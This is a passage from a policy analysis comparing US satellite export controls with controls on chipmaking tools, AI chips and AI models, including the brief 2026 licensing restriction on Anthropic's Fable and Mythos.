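The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard from Pollpeter, reported in November 2025 that China was closing the gap with the United States. The commission's *The Final Frontier* counts more than 1,060 Chinese satellites in orbit in December 2024, about 510 of them able to gather intelligence. BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, has worked worldwide since 2020 and has 49 operational satellites, against 31 for the American GPS. *How Innovative Is China's Space Industry?* (Scherer 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, also puts China ahead in navigation satellites.

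But the American lead in the number of satellites launched is larger than ever. Aviation Week reports that the United States launched 3,720 satellites and other payloads in 2025 and China 371. Most of the difference comes from SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 rocket. Launching a kilogram costs about $21,000 in China, according to MERICS, compared with $2,700–3,000 on a Falcon 9. SpaceSail, one of China's two main internet constellations, planned to have about 650 satellites in orbit by the end of 2025 but had just over 100. China still had no reusable rocket in regular service in mid-2026.

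This gap is poor evidence that the satellite controls worked. They kept American satellites and parts from China, but China now mainly lacks cheap launches. The United States pulled ahead because an American company built the first reusable rocket to make launches cheap, after Congress had tightened the controls. China's lead in navigation does not prove that the controls failed, either. China launched its first BeiDou test satellite in 2000, as Hoffner notes, so the programme was under way before the 1999 transfer could have had much effect on it.

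### Why the delay is hard to measure

To measure how long a control delayed China, we would have to compare the year China gained a capability with the year it would have gained it without the control, which we can't observe. APT put an American satellite into orbit in 1997 and a Chinese one in 2015, but the controls did not cause an 18-year delay. If APT could have kept buying from Loral, it might have waited even longer to buy a Chinese satellite. The same control can delay a country's access to good satellites while leading it to make its own sooner.

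The effect of the controls on China's pace is hard to measure, partly because there has been no period since 1990 without controls on China to compare. Chinese secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the satellites or seeing which projects waited for a missing part. In 2020 Hoffner wrote that the effect still needed research.

A good start would be to compare parts that only American companies sold with parts that Russian or European firms went on selling. For each part, engineers could estimate how many years the best Chinese version trailed the best foreign one in 1999 and again in, say, 2015. Suppose China was 15 years behind in both hardened chips and solar panels in 1999, and by 2015 was 10 years behind in chips but only 4 in panels. The controls might then account for up to six years of the remaining lag in chips. That estimate would be too high if chips were harder to make,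 and it would miss any delay to solar panels from moving engineers to chips.

Individual refusals could provide firmer dates. China failed to buy the European imaging constellation, so the time between the planned delivery and China's first comparable satellites would measure the delay to that capability. The end of Thales's ITAR-free line offers another test. If Chinese operators postponed replacements after 2013, or accepted satellites with less capacity or shorter lives, they had still been benefiting from access to European technology. If they switched to the DFH-4 without such losses, the controls on communications satellites had probably stopped delaying China by then.

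## How far the satellite case applies to AI

In their brief for CSET, Hwang and Weinstein saw reasons to delay China in AI, even temporarily, but considered decoupling a fundamentally limited way to do it. They wrote before the Commerce Department issued its first broad controls on AI chips, on 7 October 2022. The evidence from four years of those controls supports different conclusions about chipmaking machines, chips and the AI models that companies train on them.

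### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rules restricted the export to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment and expertise for making them. The United States then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other leading equipment makers, to tighten their own rules, though not to the same extent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that would have capped chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main obligations took effect.

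In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to judge applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sellers had to show that exports would not leave American customers short. By May the bureau had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, out of 3.4 million requested, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

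A Commerce official told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing had discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying them, to steer demand towards Chinese chips, and the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under Chinese import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

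The same month, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Since 19 November, chips have needed a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need one too (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). According to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the change followed suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, had diverted some to China.

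Officials can revise the chip controls themselves, whereas changing the satellite controls required an act of Congress. This lets them respond as technology spreads, but it also lets buyers prepare for the next revision. Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled foreign equipment because they expect stricter rules.

### Applying the brief's tests

| | Where the suppliers are | How fast it spreads | What China can use instead | What a delay could gain |
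|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Slowly | Chinese tools, mostly for older types of chip | Fewer advanced Chinese chips |
| AI chips | American designers, Taiwanese manufacturing | Through smuggling and rental | Huawei's chips, weaker and scarcer | Less computing power for Chinese AI |
| Trained models | United States and China | Almost at once, if the developer publishes them | Chinese models | Time to repair software before attackers exploit it |

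Chipmaking equipment fits the brief's conditions best. The six largest suppliers are in three countries, all of which restrict sales to China. By contrast, when the United States tightened its satellite controls, European governments were free to help their own companies replace American parts. Chinese toolmakers supplied only 3.2 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 9.6 per cent of what factories in China bought, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen. Another estimate puts their share of the Chinese market at 15 per cent. Nearly all the equipment they supplied was for older types of chip.

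AI chips are easier than satellites to obtain without permission. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, points to American limits on computer exports in the 1990s. Washington set a performance threshold, but buyers could combine several chips that fell below it, and ordinary chips soon improved enough to make it obsolete. Lewis expects AI chip controls to fail in a similar way and to leave China with a stronger chip industry.

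Combining chips helps only if China has enough of them. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, makes this point in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 ChinaTalk interview. McGuire assumes that Huawei can link its chips without losing performance, so total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each. Huawei's best chip in 2025 roughly matched, on paper, one that Nvidia released three years earlier. The two companies' published plans imply that Nvidia's newest chip in 2027 will have 26 times the performance of Huawei's.

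If Nvidia makes 7 to 8 million such chips in 2027, Huawei would need about 200 million to match their combined computing power. McGuire estimates that this would take 11 million silicon wafers, using assumptions meant to favour Huawei, including that 30 per cent of its chips work. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, processes about 17 million wafers a year for all its customers. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 varied widely, but the Commerce Department put it at no more than 200,000 chips.

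Huawei's history is better evidence than these projections. In 2019 it designed the most powerful AI chip in the world, on paper, and TSMC manufactured it. The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and those were substantially worse. McGuire expects China to match Nvidia's 2022 chip only in late 2027, about five years behind. Huawei could still design good chips, so most of that delay probably comes from losing its manufacturer. No comparison in the satellite record isolates the effect of a control so well. The control was not fully effective, however, since TSMC also made many of the later processors and smugglers brought them into China.

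McGuire compares Huawei's output with all of Nvidia's, but China can train strong models with far fewer chips than Nvidia makes. McGuire allows that Huawei might supply enough chips for one serious Chinese competitor. According to AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, a Chinese developer released a model in June 2026 that was reportedly trained on Chinese chips and may match the American company Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity. A chip shortage may therefore limit how many such models China can train, and how many people can use them, without preventing China from making any.

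A shortage of computing power delays a given model for less time when algorithms improve quickly. Research cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) finds that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a particular model about 27 months later if it had the same algorithms, even without more chips. Smuggling, renting or making more chips would shorten the wait. But the leader would have trained better models by then, so the delay would recur as long as the gap in computing power lasted. Satellite controls, by contrast, lost most of their effect once China could build an adequate communications satellite.

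### Lost sales and research

American satellite makers lost sales to European rivals, and some analysts expect US chipmakers to suffer similarly. *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research institute, models four levels of lost access to the Chinese market. In the most severe case, American chipmakers could sell nothing to China and would lose $77 billion in the first year, about 24 per cent of their revenue. Because they spend 17.7 per cent of revenue on research, ITIF calculates that research spending would fall by about $14 billion, from $56 billion. The industry would also support over 80,000 fewer jobs.

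| Share of China sales lost | Lost revenue, first year | Lost research spending, first year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $76.7 billion | About $14 billion |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | About $7 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | About $3 billion |
| 10% | $7.7 billion | About $1 billion |

ITIF presents the full ban as hypothetical, and the United States has never come close to imposing one. Most chips that China buys are not advanced AI chips. Nvidia had $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter. At that rate, a year's sales would be $9.6 billion, slightly more than the loss in the mildest case.

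The model also assumes that foreign competitors take every lost sale and that American firms find no other customers. This seems unlikely for AI chips, since US officials worried that exports to China would leave American buyers short. ITIF also assumes that the United States does not extend its controls to foreign goods made with American technology, although it has done so since 2022. The model is conservative in one respect, because it holds the share of revenue spent on research constant, while companies usually cut that share when revenue falls. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and the Semiconductor Industry Association, as well as Anthropic. The chip companies stand to gain from looser rules, as did the trade associations behind most estimates of satellite losses.

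Equipment makers fared differently. CSIS found that the three largest American ones increased their revenue faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure was an estimate), even as the controls tightened. They could still sell older types of equipment. Chinese customers were also buying early, so some of this revenue came at the expense of later years. In July 2024 the heads of two Dutch equipment makers told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall.

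Controls moved American production abroad. Early rules covered only equipment shipped from the United States, so firms could avoid them by shipping from factories in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. In 2016, the American firms' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times the value of US equipment exports to China. CSIS calculates that the ratio rose to 1.5 by 2020 and 3.1 by 2024. Satellite buyers avoided US rules by choosing ITAR-free products from foreign companies, while American equipment makers kept their sales but made more of the equipment abroad.

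### China's push for self-reliance

Lewis argues that controls have repeatedly created the competitors they were meant to hold back, in satellites as in machine tools and drones. But China had decided to replace foreign chip suppliers long before the main controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a 2015 plan set a target for Chinese companies to supply 30 per cent of the equipment for some advanced chips by 2025. China also came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them, although the United States had imposed no export controls on that equipment.

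Controls still strengthened China's motive to replace American technology. In April 2018 Washington barred American companies from selling chips to the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE, which Chinese leaders treated as a turning point. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American products from YMTC's supply chain, although no major US control yet applied to the company. Research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the 2022 controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS suggests that the early controls increased demand for Chinese equipment while leaving its makers free to buy American parts and advice, and that the later controls cut off this help. Allen acknowledges that the data cannot confirm this, and stockpiling of foreign tools could also explain the slowdown.

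Beijing's response to the H200 is stronger evidence that relaxing the controls would not reverse the policy. Chinese companies could have bought a chip better than any made in China, and their government held them back. If Washington had never imposed the controls, Beijing might have felt less urgency, but it now seems unwilling to depend on American chips even when they are for sale.

### The Cold War precedent

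From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) see CoCom as a warning about controls that depend on allies. Its list of controlled exports began narrow but grew over time, which made the rules harder to enforce and gave members more reason to break them. In the 1980s US analysts discovered that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union machinery for making quieter submarine propellers.

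CoCom's controls also come with an estimate of the time gained, which the satellite case lacks. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, thought the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But Mountain was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon reported that weak enforcement had helped the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

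Lind and Mastanduno believe that controls on China will be harder to sustain than those on the Soviet Union were. America's allies feel less threatened by China than they did by the Soviet Union, and they trade with it far more. The Soviet economy was also bad at using the technology it acquired, while Chinese companies are good at it, so each smuggled machine or chip is likely to help China more. Their argument is most worrying for controls on chipmaking equipment, which would lose much of their force if the Netherlands or Japan withdrew.

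### Controls on AI models

The January 2025 framework would also have required licences to export model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The Trump administration withdrew the framework, and the government had no such rule in force when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards for general use, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners received Mythos.

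Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, even one living in the United States, could use either model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls on an AI model.

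The restriction lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also rejected more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to test future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

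Foreign availability, which undermined the satellite controls, was a problem for the controls on Fable from the start. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the risk was small, but if its tests were sound, foreigners who were denied Fable could get most of the same capabilities elsewhere.

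Fewer models have more advanced capabilities. In July, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting recent flaws in a piece of browser software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on about 20 tasks. A temporary restriction on the strongest models could therefore give defenders time to repair their software. The June order initially worked against this because it also cut off the defenders who were using Mythos.

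Woodward and Rogoyski compare controls on models with CoCom and with controls on encryption and satellite navigation. CoCom restricted machines and blueprints, whereas the June order restricted access to a running service. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely abandoned the controls by 2000. Open-weight models are hard to control for the same reason, since anyone can download and copy them. Fable's customers use it on servers in data centres and never receive the weights. Washington can cut off such a service within days, and much more completely than it could stop a foreign manufacturer from using American satellite parts it already had.

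Woodward and Rogoyski take their satellite precedent from the GPS navigation signal rather than the 1999 controls on satellite exports. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou so that they would not have to rely on GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski expect countries, including US allies, to look for alternatives to American AI for the same reason. But few can afford to train leading models of their own, so many are likely to adopt open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese.

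Some customers were switching to Chinese models before June. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. They also describe the Chinese company Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the Commerce Department's letter of the day before. Z.ai may have chosen its timing and advertising in response, but it could not have trained the model in a day. Most of the growth on OpenRouter probably came from low prices and open access, though the June order gave foreign customers another reason to switch.
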